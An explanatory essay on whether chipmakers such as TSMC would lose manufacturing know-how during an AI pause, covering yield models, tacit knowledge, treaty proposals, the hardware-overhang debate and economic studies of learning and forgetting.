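# Would semiconductor manufacturing know-how decay during an AI pause?

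## What chipmaking know-how is and how it could be lost

Semiconductor manufacturing know-how is everything a company needs to run and improve a chipmaking process: recipes, production records, properly adjusted machines, suppliers, and staff skills. Very few companies have it for the most advanced chips. By 2023 one of them, TSMC of Taiwan, held over 90 percent of the market for chips below 10 nanometres, according to Microwave Journal. TSMC is a foundry, meaning it makes chips to other companies' designs. Its newest factories produce processors for phones and computers, as well as AI accelerators, the chips that train and run AI models. An AI pause, meaning an agreed or imposed halt to some part of AI development, could therefore reduce these factories' orders by an amount that would depend on what the pause prohibited. The skill of making the most advanced chips might then fade, or making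 the other products might preserve it.

Chipmakers learn by making chips. TSMC's *Celebrating One Billion 7nm Chips* (2020) says, "The more chips you make, the more you learn." If learning depends on volume, a large drop in orders would also mean a large drop in learning. But according to the same article, demand for the most advanced chips once came from a few products, chiefly PC processors and graphics chips, before smartphones widened it. The industry kept advancing for decades on orders that had little to do with AI. Whether know-how would decay during a pause therefore depends on what it consists of and how much of it relies on AI orders in particular.

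### How a leading-edge chip is made

Chips begin as a wafer, a thin disc of very pure silicon, usually 300 millimetres across. The factory, or fab, builds many identical chips on the wafer at once, layer upon layer. Grunewald and Phenicie describe the basic cycle in *How AI Chips Are Made*. A machine coats the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical and shines ultraviolet light on it through a mask that carries the pattern. Developing the coating opens gaps in it, and etching removes the material under the gaps. Other machines polish the surface flat, wash off residue and implant atoms that change the silicon's electrical behaviour. The fab repeats the cycle with different patterns until the transistors are complete, then lays the metal wiring above them using much the same methods. Afterwards a packaging plant cuts the wafer into chips, tests them and encloses the good ones.

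Making a single chip takes more than 500 stages and four to six months, according to Microwave Journal. The time in the fab has grown with each node, or generation of manufacturing process. (TSMC's recent nodes are N5, N3 and N2; the numbers no longer measure anything on the chip.) SemiAnalysis put this time at about three months for N5 and much longer for N3, which needs some 30 to 35 exposures with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes EUV machines. The leading edge, meaning the newest one or two nodes in volume production, now includes N2. In 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap* reported that TSMC was ramping up N2 in Hsinchu, close to its research centre, and in Kaohsiung.

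According to Intel's *How a Semiconductor Factory Works*, a typical fab holds about 1,200 multimillion-dollar tools, costs about $10 billion and takes three to five years to build. Automatic handlers carry the wafers from tool to tool, so hardly anyone touches them. Grunewald and Phenicie note that engineers and technicians still oversee the line, maintain it and make it more efficient. So the human skill that could be lost is mostly in keeping hundreds of steps within tolerance and working out what went wrong when one drifts.

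### Yield and defect density

The usual measure of how well a fab does this is yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. Yield alone can mislead because a large chip is more likely to contain a defect than a small one. TrendForce's *TSMC’s 2nm Trial Yield Reportedly Exceeds 60%* quotes a post by Pat Gelsinger, the former head of Intel, complaining that anyone who cites a yield without the chip's size does not understand the subject. Engineers therefore prefer defect density (D0), the average number of chip-killing defects per square centimetre of wafer.

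The simplest formula connecting the two is

Y = exp(−A × D0)

where Y is the yield and A the area of the chip in square centimetres. The reasoning is short. A chip of area A collects A × D0 defects on average. If defects land at random and independently, their number on any one chip follows the Poisson distribution, and the probability of finding none at all is exp(−A × D0). Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare spell out the assumptions: defects are points, every one of them causes a fault, and the position of one has no bearing on the position of the next.

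At a defect density (D0) of 0.1 per cm², about 90% of phone chips measuring 1 cm² would work, compared with about 45% of AI chips measuring 8 cm². At a D0 of 0.5, those yields would fall to about 61% and 2%. A 300 mm wafer has an area of about 707 cm², enough for about 88 of the AI chips if one ignores the waste at the rim. About 40 of them would work at the lower D0 and one or two at the higher. Processing a wafer costs roughly the same however many of its chips work, so the higher D0 would raise the cost of each working phone chip by about half and that of each working AI chip more than twentyfold.

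The formula underestimates the yield of large chips, because defects cluster. Several often land on the same chip and leave its neighbours clean, so fewer chips fail than the formula predicts. Bogdanov, Bogdanova and Dshkhunyan, in *Statistical Yield Modeling for IC Manufacture*, trace this discovery to 1964. Leachman (2014), in *Yield Modeling and Analysis*, finds the simple formula accurate for small chips and low defect counts and recommends others for large ones. These include Murphy's formula, Y = ((1 − exp(−A × D0)) / (A × D0))², and the negative binomial, Y = (1 + A × D0/α)^(−α), in which a smaller α means stronger clustering. *Chiplet Actuary* (2022) lists the negative binomial among the most widely used. With α set at 2, well inside the range that Bogdanov and colleagues call typical, the three formulas compare as follows.

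| Chip and defect density | Simple formula | Murphy | Negative binomial (α = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cm², D0 = 0.1 | 90% | 91% | 91% |
| 1 cm², D0 = 0.5 | 61% | 62% | 64% |
| 8 cm², D0 = 0.1 | 45% | 47% | 51% |
| 8 cm², D0 = 0.5 | 2% | 6% | 11% |

Designers also reduce losses by building spare units into large chips, so that the maker can switch off a faulty part and sell the rest. Even so, defects lower the yield of the large chip far more than that of the small one in every column. A fab can serve phone customers tolerably well at a defect density that would make large AI chips a very poor business.

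These values are realistic. Cutress (2020), in *'Better Yield on 5nm than 7nm'*, reported a D0 of 0.10 to 0.11 for N5 in August 2020, soon after volume production began, and noted that anything below 0.5 usually counts as good. AnandTech's *Early TSMC 5nm Test Chip Yields 80%, HVM Coming in H1 2020* had used a D0 of about 1.27 for early test chips, which gave a 1 cm² chip a yield of 32%. The fall from 1.27 to about 0.1 is the result of yield learning, in which engineers find and remove the causes of defects while the line is producing wafers.

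Each step has little room for error because, as Leachman points out, the defect densities of the separate steps in the simple formula add up to D0. If 500 steps shared a D0 of 0.1 equally, each could leave only one fatal defect on every seven wafers. When Leachman and Neil Berglund surveyed the fabs of five chipmakers in 2002 and 2003, losses with a recognisable pattern outweighed those from random specks in most of the processes they analysed. For example, films came out uneven near the wafer's edge, or a machine slipped out of adjustment and spoiled a batch. Engineers at these fabs mapped the dead chips, looked for rings, stripes or a bad centre, and then checked which machines the bad wafers had in common. "We work on the problems that we can see," one of the companies said, admitting a bias in this approach.

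### Where the know-how sits

Some of this knowledge is on paper or in databases. Much of the rest is tacit knowledge, skill that people and teams have not written down and often cannot. Appleyard, Hatch and Mowery (1996), in *Managing the Development and Transfer of Process Technologies*, studied how chipmakers moved a new process from the development fab to the production fab, and concluded that many steps rested on "art and know-how rather than science". The documents transferred with a process often covered single steps and left out many of the failed experiments. Those were recorded only in an engineer's lab book or memory, so the engineer had to move with the process.

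Staff at one firm in the study, given the invented name Multiplex Electronics, filled a large binder with every specification of the new process and a section on how it tended to fail. Even with this documentation, the firm brought engineers and technicians from the production fab to the development site for six months to a year, put twenty to thirty people on the transfer team, and had both fabs partly process more than 200 test wafers to compare the results.

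Know-how also sits in the machines and the building. Under an Intel policy called Copy Exactly, every factory running a process uses the same equipment and the same recipe. In a talk from Stanford's entrepreneurship programme, STVP (2024), a speaker from the company said the copying extended to the paint, the tiles and the air conditioning. McDonald, in *The Evolution of Intel's Copy EXACTLY! Technology Transfer Method*, recalls that engineers could easily trace a bad result until about the one-micron generation, when processes came to have too many variables. Copying everything is the safe course when nobody can tell which differences matter. An Intel plant manager told Tom's Hardware, in *Intel's 65 nm yields already at 90 nm level*, that a difference in humidity alone could change yields substantially, and that the staff in Arizona had spent weeks matching the air in Oregon. *Process Innovation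 and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* concludes from statistical analysis that part of what engineers learn while developing a process is specific to the place where they learned it, and that the company in effect loses that part when it moves the process elsewhere.

Sensors and software have surely captured some of this know-how since the 1990s. TSMC describes fitting its equipment with extensive sensors and using machine learning to interpret the data. But the records are still incomplete. SEMI, the industry's trade association, has urged fabs to record what their experts "see, hear, and think" while investigating a yield problem, which suggests that the databases don't already hold it. Vincent DeGiorgio, a risk specialist with four decades in the field, has assembled an 800-page handbook of such "tribal knowledge". TechSoda, introducing an interview with DeGiorgio, asserts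 that the industry is losing experience faster than it can train newcomers. This is a judgement rather than a measurement, but it describes an industry in a building boom, and people who leave take knowledge with them whether or not there is a pause.

Appleyard and colleagues argue that the ability to bring in a new process belongs to the organisation, and that hiring a rival's best process engineers may be necessary to copy that rival but is not sufficient. Layoffs during a pause could therefore destroy a capability by breaking up the team, even if every engineer found work elsewhere in the industry. But a team that stayed together to work on phone processors would keep most of what it knew.

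Finally, much of the knowledge lies outside the chipmaker. Stratechery's *Chips and China* explains that each EUV machine depends on more than 800 suppliers, including Zeiss for the mirrors and TRUMPF for the laser. Customers also matter. According to Stratechery, TSMC could commit to EUV partly because Apple was sure to buy large volumes once the technique worked.

### Three kinds of loss

"Losing the know-how" can mean different things. The most literal is that fabs can no longer run their existing processes well. They would still have the machines, but engineers would take longer to find faults, and D0 would slowly rise. In the simple formula, a rise from 0.1 to 0.2 would cut the phone chip's yield from 90% to 82% and the AI chip's from 45% to 20%. In a bad case, a line that had stood idle would need months of fresh yield learning before it produced chips worth selling.

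Age alone does not cause this. In 2022, seven of TSMC's 26 factories were more than 20 years old, according to Stratechery, and one from 1990 was still using the small wafers of its day. Steady customers had kept them going. But their processes are simple by present standards, so their survival doesn't show whether a leading-edge line could last without orders.

A different kind of loss is that the next node comes late or never. Running N2 well does not teach a company how to build its successor, which may need new machines and materials. Semiconductor Engineering's *Transferring Skills Getting Harder* reports that training has become so specific to each node that foundries put entirely different teams on the next one, and that large chipmakers have developed chips at every node, even some they never sold, because the knowledge differs so much between nodes. Yet some knowledge clearly carries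 over. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC discloses N2 defect density* reports that N2, despite using a new type of transistor, had a lower defect density than N3, N5 and N7 at the same stage of development. It is unclear whether that knowledge would survive a gap of several years.

Chipmaking progress can slow without any know-how decaying. If N2's successor arrived three years late for lack of money, but N2 meanwhile ran at the same defect density or a better one, chips would be worse than they would otherwise have been, but nobody would have forgotten how to make them. *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* found that bringing a new process into a fab disrupts learning on the existing ones, because it draws away scarce engineers to debug it. A fab that postponed its next node might therefore run its current one better for a while. Delay leads to decay only if the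 people and suppliers who would have built the next node disperse in the meantime.

The remaining, narrower possibility is that the industry could lose skills it uses only, or almost only, for AI chips. An AI accelerator sits beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), whose layers connect through tiny vertical channels in the silicon. TSMC joins the processor and memory on a common base using a method it calls CoWoS. Grunewald and Phenicie give the example of Nvidia's H100, which has one large processor and six memory stacks in a single package. An ordinary phone processor needs no HBM beside it, so phone orders could keep the wafer lines in excellent condition but do little to maintain the skills of the people who stack the memory and assemble these packages. Losing those skills would not affect phone buyers, but it would hinder anyone who wanted to build accelerators again after the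 pause.

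## What different AI pauses would do to chip factories

"AI pause" can mean measures that would affect a fab in very different ways. One might stop companies from training new models but let them keep buying chips, while another might close the factories. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, wants governments to prevent the creation of superintelligence, AI smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. It has drafted a treaty that combines several such measures. The first version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* (If Anyone Builds It, 2025), appeared in September 2025 on the website for a book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) expanded it that November, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) condensed the expanded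 version the following May. The September draft puts a new international agency in charge, under a council of fifteen states. The later texts give control to the United States and China, each with a veto, and to a technical body under them.

### A halt to training

Article IV of the treaty would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the individual calculations a chip performs. Scher and colleagues note that DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about three times that many to train. The ban would therefore stop frontier training, but companies could keep running the models they already had, as long as they housed any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s in a facility open to inspectors.

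Article VI would let chip production continue too. Inspectors would track each AI chip from the fabrication of its processor and memory through testing, packaging and assembly until its owner installed it in a declared facility. Sales between member states would normally go through. A factory would have to stop making AI chips only if inspectors could not track its output, and it could start again once they could. MIRI writes in the summary that factories must accept monitoring "or else shut down".

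According to the notes to this article on If Anyone Builds It, the drafters preferred monitoring to closure partly because AI chips have uses that involve no further AI development, and a ban would forfeit their value. The supply chain is also concentrated enough to monitor, since TSMC dominates the main processors and two or three companies dominate HBM. Phone chips are made on some of the same production lines, but inspectors could identify the AI chips by their large HBM capacity and their specialised circuits for multiplying matrices.

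Inspection doesn't have to cost much. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* compares the chip rules in another proposal, Plan A, with American rules on addictive medicines. Factories that make Xanax must register and submit to inspection, yet a month's supply costs $14. The comparison is reasonable for the price of a chip, but it doesn't address how many chips anyone would buy after losing the right to train new models on them.

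Orders could fall sharply even while production remained legal. Scher and colleagues added a paragraph to Article VI that allows the council to cap the yearly output of AI chips, to stop any country from building up capacity for a sudden rush to superintelligence. The cap would still allow countries to replace old chips and would permit "modest expansion for approved applications".

Replacement orders would start very low, because in a growing market most chips in use were bought recently. Suppose purchases had doubled every year before the cap and each chip lasted five years. In the first year of the cap, owners would replace only the chips they had bought five years earlier, a sixteenth of what they bought in the year before the cap. Orders would then double each year, returning to their old level in the fifth year and averaging about 39% of it over the five years. If purchases had instead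 grown 30% a year, orders would start at 35% of the old level and average 63%. So even a treaty that permits production could cause a deep slump in AI chip orders for several years. How badly this would hurt TSMC depends on AI's share of its wafers.

Orders would fall further if verification failed. Under Article VII, owners would have to switch off any AI hardware whose use inspectors could not check, and hardly anyone would buy new chips they could not use. Scher and colleagues think secure monitoring built into the chips is probably two to five years away, so verification would at first depend on on-site inspectors.

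The notes on *If Anyone Builds It* also mention a fallback. If governments could not monitor production or prevent smuggling, they could ban all new AI chips and send inspectors to confirm that the fabs were making only other chips. The industry would then lose skill mainly in HBM stacking and CoWoS packaging.

Companies have already tried much smaller halts. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) described a pause in training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, announced that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. OpenAI's pause and Anthropic's minimum delay are both shorter than the four to six months it takes to make a chip, so neither gave buyers much reason to cancel chips that would arrive after it ended.

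The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act could cut chip orders much more than MIRI's treaty, even if it didn't regulate fabs. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in September 2026, and Congress has not passed it. According to Reason magazine's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (November 2026), the bill would pause advanced AI development and outlaw systems with certain "precursor" traits. If those traits cover models already in use, as the headline asserts, companies could no longer run them and would lose most of their reason to buy AI chips.

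### A ban on better chipmaking

*Article VIII* of MIRI's treaty, from If Anyone Builds It, would affect development of the next process node. It lists "Advancements in the fabrication of AI-relevant chips or chip components" as restricted research, along with designing faster or more efficient AI chips. A research division would class each activity as Controlled or Banned. Controlled work could continue under monitoring, but nobody could carry out, fund, teach, publish or supply tools for banned work.

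Scher and colleagues narrowed much of this article in November 2025. The September draft restricted any change in training methods that made frontier models more capable or AI more efficient. The November text restricts changes that would significantly raise capabilities toward superintelligence or "dramatically reduce" the computing needed to reach it. It also limits the whole article to research that would materially advance toward superintelligence or undermine verification, and it expressly permits work on applications such as drug discovery. But the wording of the two items on chips did not change, and MIRI's May 2026 summary still includes fabrication methods for AI chips in the list.

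It is unclear how much process research these items would stop. Phone processors and AI accelerators are made with the same processes, so almost any new node is an advance in fabricating AI-relevant chips. Inspectors cannot separate research for phone chips from research for AI chips, even though they can tell the finished products apart. Read literally, the article would let the authorities block N2's successor even if Apple were its only customer.

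The drafters' reasons partly support a narrower reading. Scher and colleagues want to stop research into new chipmaking methods that inspectors could not track, because monitoring works only while chipmaking remains complicated and concentrated. Another expensive node at TSMC would keep it that way. However, they also object to more efficient AI chips, because a data centre that draws less electricity is easier to hide, and chips made on a new node normally use less power. That argument suggests they would want to ban N2's successor.

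If the authorities banned advances in chip fabrication, existing lines could keep running, though it is less clear whether engineers could keep raising their yield, since that is also an advance in fabrication. Engineers developing the next node would have to move to current production or leave. Giving the work controlled status instead would be far milder, because the same teams could continue it while inspectors read their results.

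Article IX would let the authorities interview people who had worked on restricted topics and track where they worked. MIRI cites as a precedent the International Science and Technology Center, which offered Soviet nuclear researchers peaceful work. A similar scheme might keep process engineers employed, but those who took other work through it would fall out of practice, and their teams would still break up.

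The treaty would also restrain toolmakers, which depend on growth. Sales of AI chip manufacturing equipment, even between members, would need case-by-case approval, which in the November version means the consent of every member of the council. The notes on If Anyone Builds It justify this on the grounds that an AI chip lasts a few years but a fab can keep making them for many, and that a country might join the treaty, build up a supply chain and then withdraw. Both versions would still let members freely trade equipment for making other advanced chips. EUV machines can make either kind, so the effect on toolmakers would depend heavily on how officials classified these machines.

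Withdrawing from the agreement would directly endanger a state's working fabs, because Article XV of the November report would require the state to hand over its advanced chipmaking equipment or disable it permanently. Taiwan, where TSMC does most of its manufacturing, might not be a formal member. Scher and colleagues suggest that it could instead declare itself bound by the agreement, as it does with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

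### Removing the supply chain

A loss of chipmaking know-how would appeal to people who want to prevent superintelligence. Scher and colleagues estimate that if governments agreed to decommission existing chips and their supply chain, a country that broke the agreement might need a decade or more to build the necessary infrastructure, giving others time to intervene. They give no calculation for this figure, which covers buildings and machines as well as skill. They chose not to recommend decommissioning because they believe inspectors can track chips and verify their use with less of a burden on everyone.

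In *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain* (2026), AI safety researcher David Scott Krueger recommends that governments agree to get rid of advanced AI chips and the factories that make them. Governments could buy out the companies and pay generously for any chips handed in. To prevent a restart, they might also have to monitor former industry workers. Like Appleyard and colleagues, Krueger thinks the skill lies in the company as a team, and he says this is why Chinese industrial espionage has failed at TSMC.

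A reader of the post asked whether Krueger meant to shut TSMC entirely. The proposal seemed to assume that factories would keep making phones and laptops, but it also mentioned closing the mines that supply high-quality silicon. Krueger had argued that consumers would hardly notice if AI hardware went back ten years, since phones and laptops have improved so little.

The objection still stands. If TSMC continued making this year's phone processors, its teams would keep the skill that the plan is supposed to eliminate. If it returned to the processes of ten years ago, which did not use EUV, the skill might fade, but everything that uses advanced chips would lose performance and battery life. Another reader objected that medicine, finance and scientific research all rely on computing. A defender of the post answered that for now it would be enough to stop adding computing capacity, which is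 a far milder plan and closer to MIRI's fallback.

The plan would also have to cover companies other than TSMC. Krueger estimates that Samsung and Intel are perhaps a few years behind TSMC, so closing TSMC alone would set the industry back by about that much. He concedes that the task gets harder as the technology spreads.

### The dispute over a hardware overhang

A common argument against pausing AI assumes that chipmaking know-how would not decay. If chips kept improving while developers could not train larger models, unused computing power would build up, and developers could use all of it as soon as the pause ended. This build-up, called a hardware overhang, might cause a sudden jump in what AI can do, leaving safety researchers less time to study each level of capability than they would have had under steady progress.

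*Against “argument from overhang risk”*, an August 2023 post on the discussion site LessWrong, disputes this, but a commenter defended the argument with a rough estimate. The commenter supposed that Nvidia would release three generations of graphics cards on successive TSMC nodes during a three-year pause. The RTX 4090 was about four times as good as the 3090 at running AI models, so three steps of that size would give 64 times as much computing for the same money. The commenter allowed another factor of 64 for better algorithms and a factor of 8 for greater willingness to spend. Together, these factors would make the largest training run about 32,000 times bigger.

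At least two of these factors look too high. Nvidia released the 3090 in 2020 and the 4090 in 2022, so three years would bring one and a half generations and a factor of 8. For algorithms, Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, or 27-fold over three years. The calculation also assumes that the pause stops only large training runs. If the authorities banned everything in MIRI's Article VIII and enforced the ban, chips and algorithms would barely improve.

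| Growth over a three-year pause | Commenter's figures | Slower chip and algorithm trends | Article VIII fully enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing per dollar | 64 | 8 | about 1 |
| Algorithms | 64 | 27 | about 1 |
| Spending on one training run | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Combined | about 32,800 | about 1,700 | about 8 |

The last column keeps the commenter's guess about spending, although investors might well lose interest in an activity that governments had banned.

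The post's author expects even a halt to large training runs to slow hardware progress. AI companies would order fewer chips, so manufacturers would spend less on research and new capacity, and fewer people would enter the field. Much of the missed work has to happen in sequence, so money could not quickly make up for it afterwards. The author also points to the chip shortage of 2023, when manufacturers expanded cautiously despite the boom. They would presumably be even more cautious after losing their largest customers.

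Commenters on *Against “argument from overhang risk”* suggested that the shortage might only reflect physical limits on how fast anyone can build, or that Nvidia, with little competition, was holding back output to raise its profits. They also said that Nvidia sells cards for video games, and that demand for chips to run existing models would keep growing. Another commenter thought that existing commitments would protect hardware research for a few years, and that only a pause of five years or more, which the whole world expected to continue, would put people off joining the field. The author replied by asking whether Nvidia really planned without regard to demand, and what would happen if the pause lasted ten years.

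Much of this disagreement comes from people picturing different pauses. One commenter accepted the author's reasoning for a thorough halt to AI research, but thought that halting only the largest training runs would leave about 90% of the overhang problem, because expertise and a limited supply chain constrain hardware more than demand does. That seems right for a short halt, when chips are still on order and existing models are still in use. It is much less convincing for a long one, because chip orders pay for the expertise. Another commenter wanted to target chip factories directly, because a five-year delay to a large factory would be harder to make up than a delay in software. Of the pauses discussed in this exchange, that one would do the most to disperse the people who know how to make chips.

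There are few historical tests. In late 2023, Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts, a research group that studies technological trends, searched several hundred graphs of technical progress for an overhang, in which a technology stalls for some outside reason and then catches up quickly because its inputs have improved in the meantime. The graphs came from a database of 135 entries and a collection of 21 case studies.

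The closest match was the land speed record. The Second World War interrupted record attempts in 1939, while air forces paid for the development of jet engines. A jet-powered car broke the record in 1963, and two years of very fast progress followed, though speeds never quite returned to the old trend. Jet engines could improve without demand from racing drivers, who were a negligible part of the market. AI companies are a major part of the market for graphics chips and the entire market for Google's TPUs, so Heninger expected AI hardware to progress more slowly during a pause.

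The search is weaker evidence than the number of graphs suggests because, as one commenter noted, pauses imposed from outside are rare, so an overhang had few chances to appear. The commenter suggested the US Navy as a possible example, since it built aircraft carriers very quickly after the interwar naval limitation treaties lapsed. Heninger looked into this and found the tonnage figures too unreliable to use, and a writer on naval history replied that the navy built the carriers because of the war, not because the treaties had ended.

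Nuclear power is closer to a case of lost know-how. Reactors were getting cheaper in the 1960s until tighter safety rules reversed the trend. Heninger notes that even the industry's advocates hope only to return to that decade's construction costs, about a tenth of today's, rather than reach the far lower costs the old trend would have produced by now. A commenter who saw the unused reactor designs as an overhang still agreed that the industry would not fully catch up. The workforce and factories that steady construction would have created do not exist, so growth would be slow until the industry had rebuilt itself, and then speed up.

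## How fast factories learn and forget

The skill a chipmaker would lose in a slump depends on how quickly its factories learn from production and how quickly they forget without it. Economists have estimated both rates. Several studies of learning used data on chips, but the best-known studies of forgetting used data on ships, aircraft and cars.

### The learning curve

The usual formula for learning is

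cost = a × n^(−b)

where cost is what the factory spends on one more unit, n is cumulative output (everything it has made so far), a is the cost of the first unit, and b measures how fast the factory learns. Each doubling of n multiplies the cost by 2^(−b). If cost falls 20% per doubling, 2^(−b) is 0.8 and b is about 0.32. A chip that cost $100 after the first million would then cost $80 after two million, $64 after four million and $51 after eight million. At a constant rate of production each doubling takes twice as long as the one before, so most of the saving comes early.

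People in the chip industry long said that costs fell 28% with each doubling of total output. Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, traced this figure to a magazine article and a government study from the 1970s, which had only compared average prices with total output. They made a more careful estimate for DRAM, the main working memory of computers, using 32 firms' quarterly shipments from 1974 to 1992. The data covered seven generations of chips, from about 4,000 bits to about 16 million. On average, costs fell 20% with each doubling. Most of this came from better yield. As much as 90% of output could be faulty early in a generation's production, and less than 10% later.

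The firms did not publish their costs, so Irwin and Klenow inferred them from prices. They assumed that each firm chose its most profitable output given its rivals' output, which ties the gap between price and cost to market share. Their estimate of the average learning rate barely changed when they varied their assumption about how strongly buyers respond to price.

The effect of time is harder to separate from that of volume. Output and the calendar advance together, so costs might fall because engineers have had longer to work on the process. When Irwin and Klenow allowed for a steady trend over time, the average learning rate fell only to 18%, but the estimate for the 1M chip fell from 18% to 1% and that for the 16M chip from 16% to 7%. If time spent on a process matters as well as volume, a chipmaker that lost orders but kept its engineers would lose less than the formula implies.

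*Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* supports this view, finding that costs fell because of deliberate work to raise yield, not as a by-product of making more chips. That work requires people to study the wafers for evidence of how to improve yield.

The 20% figure may also be a little high. *Learning by Doing and Multiproduction Effects Over the Life Cycle*, another analysis of DRAM makers, found slower learning after accounting for firms making several products at once. However, in *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector*, Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues (2026) estimated a similar rate, about 22% per doubling, using newer, confidential industry data from 2004 to 2019. Like Irwin and Klenow, they had to estimate costs with a model, and their data stop just before N5 entered volume production.

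Firms also learn from each other. Irwin and Klenow estimate that a firm learned about three times as much from a chip it made itself as from one made by a rival, whether the rival was at home or abroad. But a firm's rivals together had usually made more than three times as many chips as it had, so their combined output added more to its experience than its own did. Goldberg and colleagues also found strong learning across borders, and they estimated much slower learning overall when they left out this cross-border effect. They suspect that customers and suppliers carry knowledge between the chipmakers they deal with.

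When a slump affects only one company, its rivals keep learning, and the company picks up some of what they learn. But an AI pause would reduce orders across the industry at the same time. Companies at the leading edge also have few rivals to learn from.

### What one generation teaches the next

Irwin and Klenow's most important finding for a pause is that little experience carried over from one generation of memory chips to the next. They estimated that making a 4K chip added about a third as much experience with 16K chips as making a 16K chip did. From 256K to 1M chips, the figure was about an eighth. In the other five cases, the carry-over was negligible or too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

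The history of the market fits these estimates. Seven firms that had never made DRAM entered during the 64K generation, while five experienced firms left. If experience with 16K chips had given a large advantage, the newcomers should have struggled.

But many newcomers had help. Goldberg and colleagues cite research showing that Samsung, Goldstar and Hyundai, the three Korean conglomerates in the business, formed 22 technology alliances with foreign firms between 1983 and 1985. They found no country outside the United States that had built a chip industry without substantial foreign technology. A company without experience can therefore catch up with help from companies that have it, but that help would be unavailable if every leading chipmaker lost the skill during the same pause.

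Other studies found more carry-over. Gruber (1998), in *Learning by Doing and Spillovers*, studied EPROMs, a type of memory that keeps its contents without power, and called learning between generations "pervasive". Goldberg and colleagues found that experience with one process lowered a foundry's costs on others. Their result is probably more relevant to TSMC because it comes from recent data on foundries, which run several nodes at once.

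Cabral and Leiblein (2001), in *Adoption of a Process Innovation with Learning‐by‐Doing*, studied which firms adopt a new manufacturing process. Firms with production experience of the immediately preceding generation were more likely to adopt, but experience with older generations made no detectable difference. This does not contradict Irwin and Klenow, because adopting a process is different from running it cheaply. It does suggest that whatever know-how carries over between generations goes out of date quickly.

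### How fast experience fades

In the simple learning curve nothing fades. A factory that closed for ten years would reopen with the same costs. To allow for forgetting, economists replace cumulative output with a stock of experience:

E(t) = d × E(t−1) + output

Here E(t) is experience at the end of a period, output is what the factory made during the period, and d is the share of earlier experience that it retained. If d is 1, E is cumulative output. If d is less than 1, the experience of a factory running at a constant rate eventually levels off, because each period's output only replaces the experience it loses.

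Lanier Benkard's 2000 study of the Lockheed L-1011 TriStar airliner is the classic evidence for forgetting. Output fell sharply in the mid-1970s, and the labour needed for each plane later rose, whereas on an ordinary learning curve it never rises. Benkard estimated that Lockheed retained about 96% of its experience from month to month, or about 61% over a year. Experience with the original model carried over only partly to a later version.

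Estimates for American shipyards in the Second World War vary far more. According to *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, a blog post on this research, Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple concluded in 1990 that the yards lost 15% to 25% of their knowledge every month. At 25% a month, only 3% would remain after a year. In *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, Thompson (2007) used better data from the National Archives to account for changes in the mix of ships, and found much lower rates of forgetting. The blog post puts them at 3% to 6% a month, close to Benkard's figure, but Thompson wrote that they "may well be zero".

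Levitt, List and Syverson (2012), in *Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing*, looked more closely at where a factory's know-how is held. They had records of nearly 200,000 cars that one assembly plant built in a year, starting just after the company redesigned the car and reorganised the line. Defects fell from about 70 per car to 20 in eight weeks, then fell more slowly to about 10. Each doubling of output cut defects by about 19%, close to the rate at which memory chip costs fell.

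Seven weeks after production began, the plant added a second shift of new workers, who had trained by watching the line for a week. Almost from the first day, they had fewer defects than the original shift. If the knowledge had been in the original workers' heads, the new workers should have repeated their early mistakes. Workstations that caused many defects on one shift also tended to cause many on the other, although different people worked at them.

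Levitt and colleagues estimated that keeping absences at the level of a good week or day all year would have reduced defects by only about 1%. They concluded that the plant stored most of its learning in its equipment and organisation, for example in adjusted tools and redesigned workstations, and much less in individual workers.

But defects started high on each new version of the car, and starting up the third version temporarily raised defects on the original, which it most resembled, by almost 30%. The same staff in the same building had to relearn a good deal, much as the memory-chip makers did with each generation.

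Levitt and colleagues also estimated that the plant lost 3% to 7% of its experience each week. At that rate, between 3% and 20% would remain after a 45-week production year without new output. But adding forgetting to the ordinary learning curve hardly improved its fit to the data. The plant never stopped for long, so its records are a poor test of the effects of a long stoppage.

The car plant evidence doesn't show that a fab could safely lose its engineers. When the new shift started, the plant still had its managers, engineers and original workers, and absent workers usually return. Fab engineers' work is also more like that of the people who adjusted the car plant's tools than that of its line workers.

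### A fall in orders, worked through

Suppose a fab has run at constant output for many years, has a learning rate of 20% per doubling of experience, and retains 61% of its experience each year, as Lockheed did. Its experience has levelled off at 1/(1 − 0.61), or about 2.56 years' worth of output. Suppose orders then halve and stay at that level.

After one year the fab has about 2.06 years' worth of experience (0.61 × 2.56 + 0.5), roughly 20% less than before. Cost is proportional to experience raised to the power −0.32, so it rises about 7%. Eventually experience settles at half its original level, and cost settles 25% above its original level.

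The same calculation gives the following results for other falls in orders.

| Orders lost | Rise in cost after one year | After three years | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 3% | 7% | 10% |
| Half | 7% | 17% | 25% |
| Three quarters | 12% | 32% | 56% |
| All | 17% | 61% | no limit |

These cost increases are modest for such large losses of orders. If the whole increase came from lower yield, a phone chip's yield would fall from 90% to about 84% one year after orders halved, and to 72% in the long run. The chipmaker would earn less, but it would still know how to make the chip. Costs keep rising only if orders stop completely, and even then the increase would take years at Benkard's rate.

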